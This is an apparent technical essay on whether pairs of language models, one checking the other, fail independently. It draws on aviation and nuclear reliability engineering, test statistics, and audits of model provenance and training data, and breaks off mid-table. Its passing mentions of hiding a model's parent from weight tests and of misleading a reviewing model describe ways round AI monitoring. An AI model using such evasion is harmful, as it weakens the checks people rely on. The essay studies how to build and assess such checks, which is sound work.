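The developer must show independence, and the current standards distinguish several kinds. *Functional independence* means that two items do different things, so a mistake in one set of requirements needn't appear in the other. *Item development independence* means that engineers develop two items differently enough to avoid making the same mistake in both. *Process independence*, such as having someone else check an engineer's work, helps remove mistakes but doesn't help the aircraft survive those that remain.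 *Physical independence* is the separation that nuclear engineers also require.

According to the Certification Management Team, writing the same requirement once as text and once as a diagram doesn't make two functions independent. The regulators recommend a backup that behaves differently and more simply, perhaps with fewer sensors. By the same reasoning, rewording the writing model's instructions for the reviewing model doesn't make their functions independent.

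### How engineers look for shared causes

ARP4761A, SAE's guide to safety assessment, includes a method called *common mode analysis*. Engineers first list every place where safety depends on two things being independent, such as a flap controller and the monitor that checks it. They then adapt to their project a questionnaire of possible shared causes of failure, including mistakes in requirements, design, manufacturing, installation and maintenance. For each pair on the list, they record whether a cause could affect both, what would happen if it did, and what would prevent it.

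The Certification Management Team found that this method gave too little guidance on development errors and recommended a separate assessment for them. It illustrates the assessment with an imaginary flap system, in which one computer lane commands the flaps and another monitors it:

| What could be wrong on both sides | Reason for accepting the design |
|---|---|
| Both lanes use the same custom chip, which could send out a wrong flap position | The receiving system checks an error-detecting code and substitutes a safe value |
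| All the sensors on the flap lever have the same design | The sensors are simple enough to analyse and test fully |
| Both lanes depend on the same standard for sending data | Another aircraft has used the standard extensively without significant problems |
| The flap controller and the cockpit warning system both have wrong requirements | Different suppliers developed the two systems for different functions |

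The regulators stress that these entries show the expected format, not what they would accept. Still, the last reason is weaker than it looks. Different suppliers and functions make an identical mistake unlikely, but Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found that different mistakes can also cause joint failures.

The result also depends on how finely engineers divide the system. If they treat a whole flight control computer as one function, they may not notice that its normal and backup modes share a weakness. If they examine every small calculation separately, each will look simple, but complex systems often fail because of how their parts interact.

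Some exposure to shared mistakes may remain. The regulators compare this with the risk that a fragment from one engine will hit another, which designers can reduce but can't always eliminate. If no practical protection exists, a manufacturer may cite the system's service history, its simplicity, additional testing or the pilots' ability to respond. Each has limits; for example, pilots can't correct a sudden error close to the ground.

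The assessment has no pass mark, unlike the nuclear diversity score, which has a loosely grounded one. The Certification Management Team calls the assessment "inherently subjective and guided by experienced judgment" and advises manufacturers to involve the regulator early. The four regulators agreed on how to carry it out, but concluded that they couldn't fully harmonise their decisions about its results without overly prescriptive rules.

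### Airbus: different computers and different programs

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first civil aircraft with a digital electrical flight control system. Ashmore and colleagues describe its design and that of the Boeing 777 from articles by Brière and Traverse, and by Yeh:

| | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Two different types | Three identical primary flight computers |
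| Processors | Motorola 68010 in one type, Intel 80186 in the other | Intel 80486, Motorola 68040 and AMD 29050 in every computer |
| Programs | Four, for control and monitoring in each type of computer | Three lanes in each computer, all programmed in Ada |
| Main source of dissimilarity | Computers, manufacturers and programs | Processors and compilers |
| Comparison | A monitoring channel checks each control channel | Lanes check each other, and the system takes the median of the computers' outputs |

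One type of Airbus computer normally controls the elevators and ailerons, and the other controls the spoilers and elevators. Thomson-CSF made the first type, while SFENA and Aerospatiale were involved in making the second. Each computer has a control channel and a monitoring channel with different software. If the two channels' outputs differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the computer disconnects and another takes over.

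One computer is enough to control the aircraft. Three would meet the safety requirements, and a fourth lets the aircraft take off with one out of order. Pilots also have mechanical control of the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser, but Airbus didn't count this when setting the safety objectives for the electrical system.

Airbus developed all the software to the highest level of the standard in force at the time. It treated the differences between the programs as an extra precaution and didn't use them to justify less work on quality.

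By the end of 1992, the A320 had flown 1.5 million hours. In one incident, the air conditioning failed on an aircraft whose elevator and aileron computers came from a batch with a component that couldn't withstand the full temperature range. Both failed, and the computers of the other type took over. This shows that using different types of computer can protect against a shared cause of failure that nobody planned for. But the cause was a hardware fault, so the incident is not evidence that the four programs would avoid the same software mistake.

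### Boeing: different processors and compilers

Boeing required the 777's primary flight computers to have at most one dangerous failure in 10 billion flight hours, with separate limits for wrong outputs and loss of function. Each of the three computers contains three lanes with different processors. Each kind of processor needed its own compiler, which translates the program into instructions the processor can run.

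Taking the median protects against one extreme output. If the three computers command 4.0, 4.1 and 30 degrees, the system uses 4.1. But if a shared mistake makes two of them command 30 degrees, the median is also 30. The system therefore also compares the dissimilar lanes inside each computer.

Using different compilers protects against a mistake in one compiler. The Certification Management Team points out that such designs don't protect against a mistake in the source code or the requirements.

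Ashmore and colleagues write that different teams developed the software for the three lanes, but they attribute most of the dissimilarity to the hardware and compilers and conclude that Boeing achieved only limited design diversity. They report that Boeing did not rely on separate programming because of its experience with the 7J7, an earlier project that led to the 777's flight controls. According to Yeh, the separate teams on the 7J7 had to ask so many questions about the requirements that doing so irreparably damaged their independence.

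Answering the teams' questions about the specification gives every team the same interpretation, so if an answer is wrong, all the programs may contain the same mistake. Refusing to answer leaves the teams to guess, and correct programs may then disagree. Bishop reports that each team in one NASA experiment asked an average of 150 questions, while a later project with a different communication procedure needed only 11 per team. A clearer specification reduces the need for contact, but any mistake in it still reaches every team.

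### One good program or several?

Two extra programs cost money that a company could spend on checking the first. Bishop treats the choice as a gamble. If *p* is the chance that a program contains no faults, the chance that at least two of three programs contain none is:

p² × (3 − 2p)

If *p* is 90%, the chance of a fault-free majority is 97.2%. A single program is therefore the better choice if spending the money for the other two on it could reduce its chance of containing a fault from 10% to below 2.8%. If *p* is 50%, three programs are no better than one by this measure, and if *p* is lower, they are worse. Only six of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs never failed, which puts *p* at about 22% and the chance of a fault-free majority at about 13%.

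But this calculation underestimates the reliability of the three programs, because it assumes that all faulty programs have the same fault. Programs with different faults may fail on different inputs, and the other two can then outvote the one that fails. A group of programs can therefore work well even when every program in it has a fault.

Developers can also use the extra programs for testing by giving all of them the same inputs and investigating every disagreement. In a repeat of the PODS reactor experiment, this method found 31 of 33 faults. Several teams reading one specification may also notice more of its gaps. Neither helps if the specification clearly states the wrong requirement. Bishop therefore suggests that using systems with different functions may make more sense, and sees several versions of one program as most useful when the requirements are well established.

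A larger study supports spending on quality first. Van der Meulen and Revilla examined more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website. Ashmore and colleagues report that the benefit of combining programs shrank as the individual programs became more reliable. One possible reason is that testing leaves mainly shared faults, as in the KFK experiment. But the website's users were not professional aircraft developers, so the effect may differ for flight software.

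### What this would mean for AI models

The aircraft rules give credit for independence on top of a demanding development process. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why machine learning doesn't fit this approach. Traditional safety engineering requires developers to understand almost completely how a system works. Developers train a large neural network on examples, and they can't analyse its workings in enough detail or test more than a fraction of the situations it may meet.

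Two language models therefore seem unlikely to qualify for the Level B option under the existing rules. Each model would first have to reach Level B, and showing that they came from different companies wouldn't help it do so. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse components generally make a system more reliable, but say the benefit is difficult to demonstrate or estimate in any particular case.

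They suggest letting machine learning contribute without making safety depend on it. In their example, a self-driving car has three layers. The main system decides how to drive. A second system, which also uses machine learning but interprets the scene differently, can intervene early, for instance by changing lanes to avoid an object that the main system has classified as a cardboard box. A simple emergency brake with a radar sensor backs up both systems, and engineers can analyse it by conventional methods.

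The second system only has to reduce how often the car needs the emergency brake. If it shares some errors with the main system, the car will brake hard more often, but the safety argument doesn't depend on their independence.

This works because engineers can define the brake's job precisely, for example as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. No simple program can check a whole research report this way, so a company that has one language model review another's reports depends much more on the two models making different mistakes.

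## Can testing prove that joint failures are very rare?

A company that uses two models could try to measure the risk of joint failure directly, by giving both models items with known answers and counting how often both are wrong. A few hundred items are enough to reveal common joint failures. But companies usually add a second model to make undetected mistakes very rare, and the rarer a failure is, the more items it takes to show this.

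### How many tests without a joint failure are enough?

Suppose two models fail together on a proportion p of inputs. If a tester picks n inputs at random from the operational distribution, the chance that none of them produces a joint failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a pair of models has a joint failure rate of 3/n, the chance of seeing no joint failures in n test items is about e⁻³, or 5%, and it is lower for higher rates. So if a tester sees no joint failures in n items, 3/n is an upper bound on the rate with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

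According to *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), an assessor needs to see 3,000 uses of safety software without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. A tester can also accept a failure and test for longer. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, state that 6,638 hours with one failure support the same claim as 4,605 hours without a failure.

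The table shows how many items it takes to support, with 95% confidence, the joint failure rate that two independent AI models would have:

| Each model is wrong on | Joint failure rate if independent | Items needed, with no joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

Each time the models become ten times more reliable, the test needs a hundred times as many items. Many companies could label 30,000 items, but after two such improvements the test would need 300 million. At one minute per label, that would keep 2,500 people busy for a year.

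The labels would also have to be far more accurate than human labels usually are. If one label in 10,000 is wrong, the largest test would appear to contain about 30,000 joint failures even if neither model made a mistake. A tester who cares only about matching errors can skip the items on which the models disagree, but this saves little work because two models that are each right 99.99% of the time agree on almost everything.

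Even these numbers are optimistic. Two independent models that are each wrong on 1% of items should produce about three joint failures in 30,000 items, so they have a 95% chance of failing a test of that size that allows none. To have an 80% chance of passing, a pair would need a true joint failure rate of about 1 in 135,000. If the test does produce three joint failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 in 3,900.

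### What the bound assumes

The bound applies to real use only if the test inputs have the same distribution as the inputs in real use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions must be identical, not just very similar. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode. The supplier's records contain no runs in this mode because nobody considers it normal use. If that combination occasionally occurs in a new customer's system, the software will fail there, even though the inputs otherwise match the old ones. A test set for two language models could similarly omit unusual wording that misleads both of them.

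A long record can also hide something that the software depends on. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program didn't use GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Years of failure-free use in places with good GPS reception would not have revealed that the program depended on GPS.

The software must also stay the same during testing. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recommends treating a safety-critical program as new after every fix and counting only the failure-free use since then, because a fix can introduce a fault. Fixing the faults that tests find helps less over time. Littlewood cites data from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

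Updating either AI model in a pair restarts the count of test items. A company could repeat a test of 30,000 items after every update, but not one of 300 million.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

Engineers have long hoped to avoid such tests by measuring each program separately and multiplying the failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show how much this method depends on the programs failing independently. They worked at NASA, where engineers wanted flight software with failure probabilities as low as one in a billion.

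In their example, three programs vote, and the system fails if two or more fail on the same run. Each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs.

1. If the failures are independent, a given pair fails together with probability 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹².
2. There are three pairs, so the system fails on about 3 × 10⁻¹² of runs.
3. An hour contains 3,600 runs, so the system fails about 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour.

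A single program would fail about once in 280 hours, and by this calculation the three together would fail about once in 93 million hours. Testers could support the one-in-a-million figure for each program with about 35 days of failure-free running, but they would need more than 30,000 years to support the system's figure directly.

Without independence, the same measurements say almost nothing about the system. Butler and Finelli put its failure probability anywhere between zero and about 1 in 100 per hour. (The upper end is closer to 1 in 200, because every system failure requires at least two programs to fail.)

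The general formula shows why:

P(system fails) = P(1 and 2 fail) + P(1 and 3 fail) + P(2 and 3 fail) − 2 × P(all three fail)

If failures are independent, you can replace each joint failure probability in the formula with the product of two small probabilities that you can measure. Otherwise, the joint probabilities stay in the formula. None of them can be larger than the failure probability of the whole system, so if the system must fail less than once in a billion hours, each pair must fail together at least that rarely. Showing this for a pair takes about as much testing as showing it for the system.

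#### A century without a joint failure

Butler and Finelli also describe how a very long test could mislead engineers. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour. This joint failure rate is over 300 times the rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour expected if the failures were independent.

A hundred years of testing is about 876,000 hours. Each program would probably fail about nine times during the test, so the engineers would have plenty of individual failures to study. But there is a 92% chance that they would see no joint failure. They might conclude that the programs fail independently and greatly overestimate the system's reliability.

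The dependence in this example is weak by the usual measure, the error correlation φ. If one pair of programs causes all the joint failures, φ between the two, counted hour by hour, is about 0.01, far below the values researchers have measured for language models.

Tests can refute independence but, as Butler and Finelli argue, can't confirm it at very low failure rates. Knight and Leveson needed only a million inputs to reject it, because their programs failed together on more than a thousand of them. If the programs had been much more reliable, Knight and Leveson might have seen no joint failures and learned little about whether the programs failed independently.

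Butler and Finelli consider whether a formula could predict rare joint failures from quantities that are easier to measure. There is no known law of human error from which to derive one, and checking it by experiment would require testing many groups of programs for more than 100,000 years each. An experiment with less reliable programs might find that they fail almost independently, but applying that result to very reliable programs would be extrapolation. It would also be extrapolation to measure φ on hard benchmark questions, where models often fail, and assume that it holds for their rarest errors.

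Systems that people use rarely but can test quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run ten inputs a second, they need only about 16 days to test for a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. In some jobs, language models can also answer test questions much faster than important ones arrive. But somebody has to decide whether each answer is correct, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than running the test.

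#### Failure-free use as a prediction

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in another 1993 paper, on validating very dependable software, by asking how long a system is likely to keep working. Ladkin and Littlewood consider this paper and Butler and Finelli's the two standard works on the subject.

Suppose an assessor starts with no reason to favour any failure rate over another, then sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing. The assessor should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the assessor would first have to see it run for about a billion hours without failing. Likewise, if a pair of AI models has handled 30,000 items without a joint failure, the assessor should give it about an even chance of producing one in the next 30,000.

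To claim more than this, the assessor needs another reason to believe that the failure rate is low. Engineers have proposed several ways to provide one.

### Testing each system to the square root of the target

Developers of self-driving cars face an extreme version of this problem. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, puts the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. It argues that society will expect machines to do a thousand times better, or one per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate on the road would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, and developers would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

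Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore treat driving decisions and perception separately. They use formal rules to show that the car's decisions are safe, given what it perceives. For perception, they compare recorded sensor data with the correct answers, and they rely on "at least two independent subsystems" to detect each object. They say about 100,000 hours of data are then enough.

Assuming independence reduces the testing needed because each system's hourly failure probability only has to be the square root of the target for the pair. If two systems fail independently and each fails once in about 32,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n bound, showing that one system fails no more than once in 32,000 hours takes about 95,000 hours without a failure, which is close to Mobileye's figure. Testing the pair directly would take 3 billion hours.

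Nobody has shown that the two systems are independent enough for this. A camera and a radar work on different physical principles, which makes many shared failures less likely, but heavy snow could affect both. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which supports Mobileye's approach, argues that only sensing failures that would break a driving safety rule matter. That reduces the number of failures to consider, but the paper accepts that engineers must still examine whether the sensing systems are independent.

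Gottschalk and colleagues calculate how much dependence the argument can tolerate. When both systems have the same small failure probability p, the joint-failure formula reduces to:

P(both fail) ≈ p² + φ × p

For two systems that each fail once in about 32,000 hours, this gives:

| Error correlation (φ) | Joint failures per billion hours | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | On target |
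| 0.00003 | 2 | 2 times too many |
| 0.01 | about 320 | 320 times too many |
| 0.4 | about 12,600 | 12,600 times too many |

The failures don't have to be exactly independent. If joint failures were ten times as common as independence predicts, engineers could still meet the target by making each system about three times more reliable. Even then, φ would have to be about 0.0001. Gottschalk and colleagues' own image networks had φ values thousands of times higher, even when trained on separate data.

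On their most favourable assumptions, they estimate that showing directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver's would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling these would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's annual economic output. Using two independent systems would reduce the number of images to 52 million, but if φ were 0.01, it would be 37 billion.

Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving φ is small enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. If joint failures are too rare to count in a feasible test, that test also cannot show that the correlation is low. The square-root method therefore saves data only for someone who already has a good reason to believe that the systems are independent.

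### Pairing a complex system with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming independent failures. The idea grew out of the assessment of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant. The plant's primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code has no mistakes. The system was required to fail in at most 1 in 1,000 emergencies. The secondary system is much simpler and doesn't depend on software, so engineers might plausibly claim that its design contains no dangerous faults.

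Call the complex system A and the simple one B, and suppose that either can shut down the reactor. B is *perfect* if there is no emergency in which its design would make it fail. Nobody can be certain of this, so an assessor gives a probability that B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby show that:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

Suppose an emergency occurs and A fails. An ordinary second system would then be more likely to fail too, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. But A's failure is not evidence about whether B is perfect, because perfection means having no fault that would cause a failure in any possible emergency, and whether B's design had such a fault was settled before this emergency began.

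The formula pessimistically assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does, so the assessor doesn't need to know how often their failures coincide.

If A fails in 1 in 10,000 emergencies and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that B is imperfect, the chance that design faults make both fail in a given emergency is at most 1 in 10 million. This bound is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99.9% chance that design faults will never make both systems fail, and a 0.1% chance that they make both fail in as many as 1 in 10,000 emergencies.

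#### Doubts that affect both systems

The multiplication is valid if the assessor knows both probabilities, but in practice they are estimates, and one doubt may affect both. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, the assessor may wonder whether B's developers misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby suggest adding a separate probability, C, for such common causes:

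P(both fail) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

They propose 1 in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for C, based on the limits that British assessors place on such claims. In the example above, C is 100 times larger than the product, so improving either system would hardly change the result.

Burns and Littlewood apply the argument to software that must finish its calculations on time. They think an assessor's doubts about A and B can be separate here, because engineers measure how fast A runs but use mathematical analysis to show that B always meets its deadlines. If the analysis has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, adding B reduces the rate of missed deadlines by a factor of at least 1,000.

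Mathematical analysis can be wrong, though. Burns and Littlewood describe a method for checking the timing of messages on a network used in cars. Researchers had "proved" it correct in 1994, and engineers used it for at least 20 million cars before someone found a flaw in 2007. In that case the flaw wouldn't have caused missed deadlines.

In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues consider a simple system, B, that is only "quasi-perfect". They find that an assessor's beliefs about B and the other system, A, may still depend on each other, even when the formula removes the dependence between A's failures and B's imperfection.

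A figure such as 1 in 1,000 for B is also hard to justify. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using experience with similar earlier systems. With no other evidence, the 3/n bound would require about 3,000 earlier systems, all known to be perfect. In practice, much of the figure comes from the assessor's confidence in the analysis of B.

#### When an AI system could use this argument

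A language model could be system A, but it couldn't plausibly be system B, because developers can't claim that it will never make a dangerous mistake. The argument therefore doesn't work for two language models, even if they come from different companies.

A language model paired with a simple program could use it. Suppose a model reviews proposed payments and should reject any that would take the day's total above $10,000, while a short program enforces the same limit. The total can exceed the limit only if the model approves such a payment and the program contains a fault. If the model misses at most 1 in 100 of these payments and the program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, the bound is 1 in 100,000 plus C. Testing the model on 300 such payments without a miss would support the 1 in 100 figure with 95% confidence.

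The chance that the program is faulty also doesn't depend on which payments people propose, because a perfect program enforces the limit on all of them. If a fraudster learns how to mislead the model, the model may miss nearly every bad payment, but the chance that the program is faulty is still only 1 in 1,000.

The argument covers only what the simple program can check, however. The program can't recognise a fraudulent invoice for $500.

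### Combining tests with a stated belief

Assessors can also use Bayes' rule to combine test results with what they already believe. Because they may choose convenient beliefs, conservative Bayesian methods require only a limited statement of belief and assume the worst about everything else. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* applies this approach to two diverse programs. It derives a cautious failure probability for the pair, then updates it after a series of uses without a failure.

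As a simplified example of how much testing contributes, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that two models fail together on at most 1 in 10,000 inputs, and makes no claim about the remaining 10% of probability. Before testing, the worst case is a 10% chance that the models always fail together, so the expected joint failure rate is about 10%. A single test input without a joint failure rules out that possibility. After many such inputs, the worst case is that the joint failure rate is somewhat above 1 in 10,000 and the tests have, by chance, not yet produced a joint failure.

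| What the assessor is 90% confident of | Worst case before testing | After 3,000 items with no joint failure | After 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1.1 in 10,000 | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| At most 1 in a million | 10% | 14 in a million | 2.3 in a million |

Without any prior belief, 3,000 such items would support only a joint failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Most of this large improvement comes from the prior belief. The same 3,000 items give a result eight times better if the assessor starts with the more optimistic statement.

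More testing also can't lower the result below the rate the assessor named. In the worst case, the pair's true rate equals that figure, so testing only removes the doubt that it is higher. An assessor who wants a lower result has to justify a stronger belief. φ is around 0.4 in several studies of current models, so it is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence that two of them almost never fail together.

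### What testing can still support

Littlewood and Rushby think random tests can feasibly support claims of failure probabilities as low as about 1 in 10,000. Sizewell B's primary system was only required to meet about 1 in 1,000, and engineers tested the system extensively after the plant received its licence.

Showing that two AI models fail together on fewer than 1 in 100 inputs takes about 300 representative test items with no joint failures, and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The result applies only to the model versions and mix of inputs tested. For example, a tester could support the claim that two models fail together on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of a firm's routine tax questions.

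Many current pairs of models would fail that test, but counting their joint failures would still be useful. In the earlier example, two models were both wrong on 46 of 1,000 questions. A tester could then say with 95% confidence that their joint failure rate is below about 6%, and a firm could use this figure to decide how many answers people should check.

If one model writes and the other reviews, a tester could test the reviewer only on the writer's mistakes. If the reviewer catches all of 300 mistakes, its miss rate is probably below 1%. If the writer is wrong on 1% of items, the rate of undetected errors is then probably below about 1 in 10,000 items. Finding those 300 mistakes in ordinary work still means checking about 30,000 items. Planting mistakes, as Song did, takes much less work, but planted mistakes may be easier for the reviewer to catch than the writer's own.

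## What could an audit establish before deployment?

Testing alone can't show that two models almost never fail together, so the claim needs other evidence too. The obvious place to look is the models' history. Before deployment, an auditor could read the developers' documents, compare the models' weights or answers, and check the training records.

Most of this evidence is more useful for rejecting a pair of models than for approving it. A single shared parent model is enough to rule out separate development, but to confirm separate development, the auditor would have to exclude every common source, including those that neither developer knows about.

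### Documents

Developers can describe a model's origins in several kinds of document:

- A *data inventory* lists the datasets used in training.
- A *supplier list* names the companies that provided data, labels or computing.
- A *model card* briefly explains what a model is for, how its developer trained it and how it did on tests.
- A *bill of materials* lists a model's components in a fixed format that software can read.

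If two bills of materials name the same base model, a simple program can find the match. That is good evidence of a common source, since developers have little reason to invent one. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence that the sources are separate. One developer may write "web data" where another writes "Common Crawl", and a list of direct suppliers leaves out the suppliers' own suppliers. The lists are also reliable only if the companies that write them report honestly.

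#### The EU's training data summary

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In July 2025, the European Commission issued a template for it. Developers must describe each kind of data in a different amount of detail:

| Kind of data | What the developer must publish | What two summaries could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones | Datasets that both developers used |
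| Licensed and other private data | General information, with names only for datasets that are already publicly known | Very little |
| Scraped web pages | The top 10% of domains by amount of content (less for small companies) | Large websites that both developers used |
| Data from users | Which of the developer's services it came from | Very little |
| AI-generated data | Names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market | A model whose outputs both developers used |

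Two summaries can therefore reveal some overlap, but not how much. Suppose two developers both name Common Crawl, and each trained on a fifth of its pages. If they picked pages at random, about a fifth of each model's pages would also be in the other's training data. If they used the same filter to pick the best-written fifth, nearly all of their pages would be the same. The summaries could look the same in both cases.

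The template is least useful for identifying data vendors that several rivals share. Two companies could buy example answers written by the same doctors, and neither would have to name the vendor.

Ghanem suggests a test that doesn't depend on what developers disclose. An auditor could plant *canaries*, such as distinctive invented details, on public web pages. If two models later repeat the same detail, both developers probably collected that page or a copy of it. The auditor has to plant the canary before training starts. A model can also train on a page without remembering it, so the auditor learns little if neither model repeats the detail.

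### Comparing the weights

An auditor who can inspect both models' weights can check whether one model started from the other, or both from a common parent, without relying on documentation. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for this.

The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the two models' weights are statistically independent. The test treats only the starting weights as random. Two models therefore count as independent if their starting weights were drawn separately, even if they trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs.

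The test relies on the order of the small processing units in a neural network. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and reordering them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. The random values a model starts with determine the order, and training doesn't normally change it. If a developer fine-tunes an existing model, the 17th unit in a layer of the new model will still resemble the 17th unit in the same layer of the old one. If the new model instead started from its own random values, the most similar unit could be anywhere in the layer.

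The test has four steps:

1. Pair each unit in a layer of model A with a unit in the same layer of model B, so that the paired units are as similar as possible.
2. Calculate the rank correlation between the units' positions in the two models.
3. Convert this into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the models are independent.
4. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

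For a layer with h units, where d is the difference between the positions of two paired units, the rank correlation is:

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (h × (h² − 1))

Suppose a layer has five units. If every unit's best match has the same position in the other model, the differences in position are all 0 and r is 1. If units 1 to 5 match units 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3, the squared differences add up to 22, and r is 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. With thousands of units, a correlation near 1 is practically impossible by chance.

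Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion more tokens than its ancestor Llama 2, an increase of over a third. The test also confirmed that a leaked model from the French company Mistral came from a larger version of Llama 2.

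A developer could hide a model's parent from this test by reordering the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that uses two sets of connections to each unit. Any reordering that preserves the model's answers should have to move both sets together, so comparing them still reveals the relationship. The test also works for models with different architectures, and it can show which layers of a large model a developer reused in a smaller one. It separated related from unrelated pairs in the experiments, but it lacks the first test's mathematical guarantee.

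#### Independent weights, identical data

To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture on the same dataset, changing only the random initialization and the order of the data. They ran four versions of the test at each of four points in training. Only one of the 16 results fell below the usual 5% threshold, about as many as chance would produce, so the models passed as independent.

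This result is correct for tracing a model's parent. But two models that learn from identical text are likely to learn many of the same false claims, and the test detects only shared parent weights, not shared errors. Passing it doesn't even establish that the models were developed separately, because that would also require them not to share data.

The auditor also needs both models' weights. Anyone can download an open model's weights, but two rivals with closed models would each have to give the auditor access to some of their most valuable secrets.

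### Tests that use only the answers

Auditors can look for a common parent without access to the weights by giving both models the same prompts. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025), the tester sends short random prompts that have no obvious continuation, counts how often the two models continue with the same token, and compares this count with the counts for unrelated models. In experiments covering over 600 models, 90–95% of the pairs the method flagged were parent and child, and it found 80–90% of all such pairs.

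*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a more recent method, which looks for inherited mistakes. It starts with multiple-choice questions that the source model gets wrong. It keeps the questions where the source model confidently gives the same wrong answer when the options are reordered, and where an unrelated model rarely gives that answer. It then counts how often the suspect model repeats the mistakes.

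In one example, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as the original on 39 of 40 selected questions, while Qwen3-1.7B matched the original on only 10. The method treats Qwen3-1.7B as unrelated because it doesn't descend from Qwen-2.5-7B, although Alibaba made both.

Across 770 pairs of models, Zhang and colleagues' method found 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. If an auditor tested 1,000 pairs, of which 100 were related, the method would miss about 12 related pairs and clear about 891 unrelated ones. A pair that passed would then have about a 1.4% chance of being related, down from 10% before the test. This is useful evidence, but Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to avoid detection.

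Tests for whether one model was derived from another leave out questions that unrelated models tend to get wrong in the same way, because those errors can't identify a parent. But those errors matter most when one model checks another, and two models could share hundreds of them and still pass.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different clue, the order of the training data. Language models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If model B assigns higher probabilities to text from later in model A's training, B probably descends from A. The test detected the parent very clearly for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. If A's developer shuffled the training data, the auditor can calculate the risk of a false alarm exactly. But the auditor needs A's training data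 in the order used for training, which few developers publish.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that separately trained models can behave more alike than a parent model and its descendant if they learned from similar data. This similarity would be a false positive for someone comparing answers to trace a model's parent, but a company that relies on one model to correct the other should take it seriously because both may make the same mistakes.

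### Checking the training records

To find out what a model learned from, and not just which model it started from, an auditor has to verify its training data. The simplest way is to repeat the whole training run, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

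Under one proposal, the developer gives the auditor the data, the code and the copies of the model that developers routinely save during training. Memorization is strongest just after a model trains on a text, so if a saved copy shows no sign of having memorized the text that supposedly came just before it, the auditor has reason to doubt the training record. The auditor then repeats a few suspicious stretches of training to see whether the results match the saved copies. The new checks take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting retraining.

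This method can miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few places. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its training data as it goes. An auditor therefore couldn't use it to check for a training environment that two companies bought from the same vendor.

By 2026, researchers had several other methods:

| Method | What the auditor can confirm | Cost | Where researchers have tried it |
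|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying randomly chosen steps | The chosen steps match the records | Rerunning those steps and some earlier ones | Fine-tuning, with a complete audit of a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Making training exactly repeatable | Any step the auditor chooses | Rerunning that step | One model built for the purpose |
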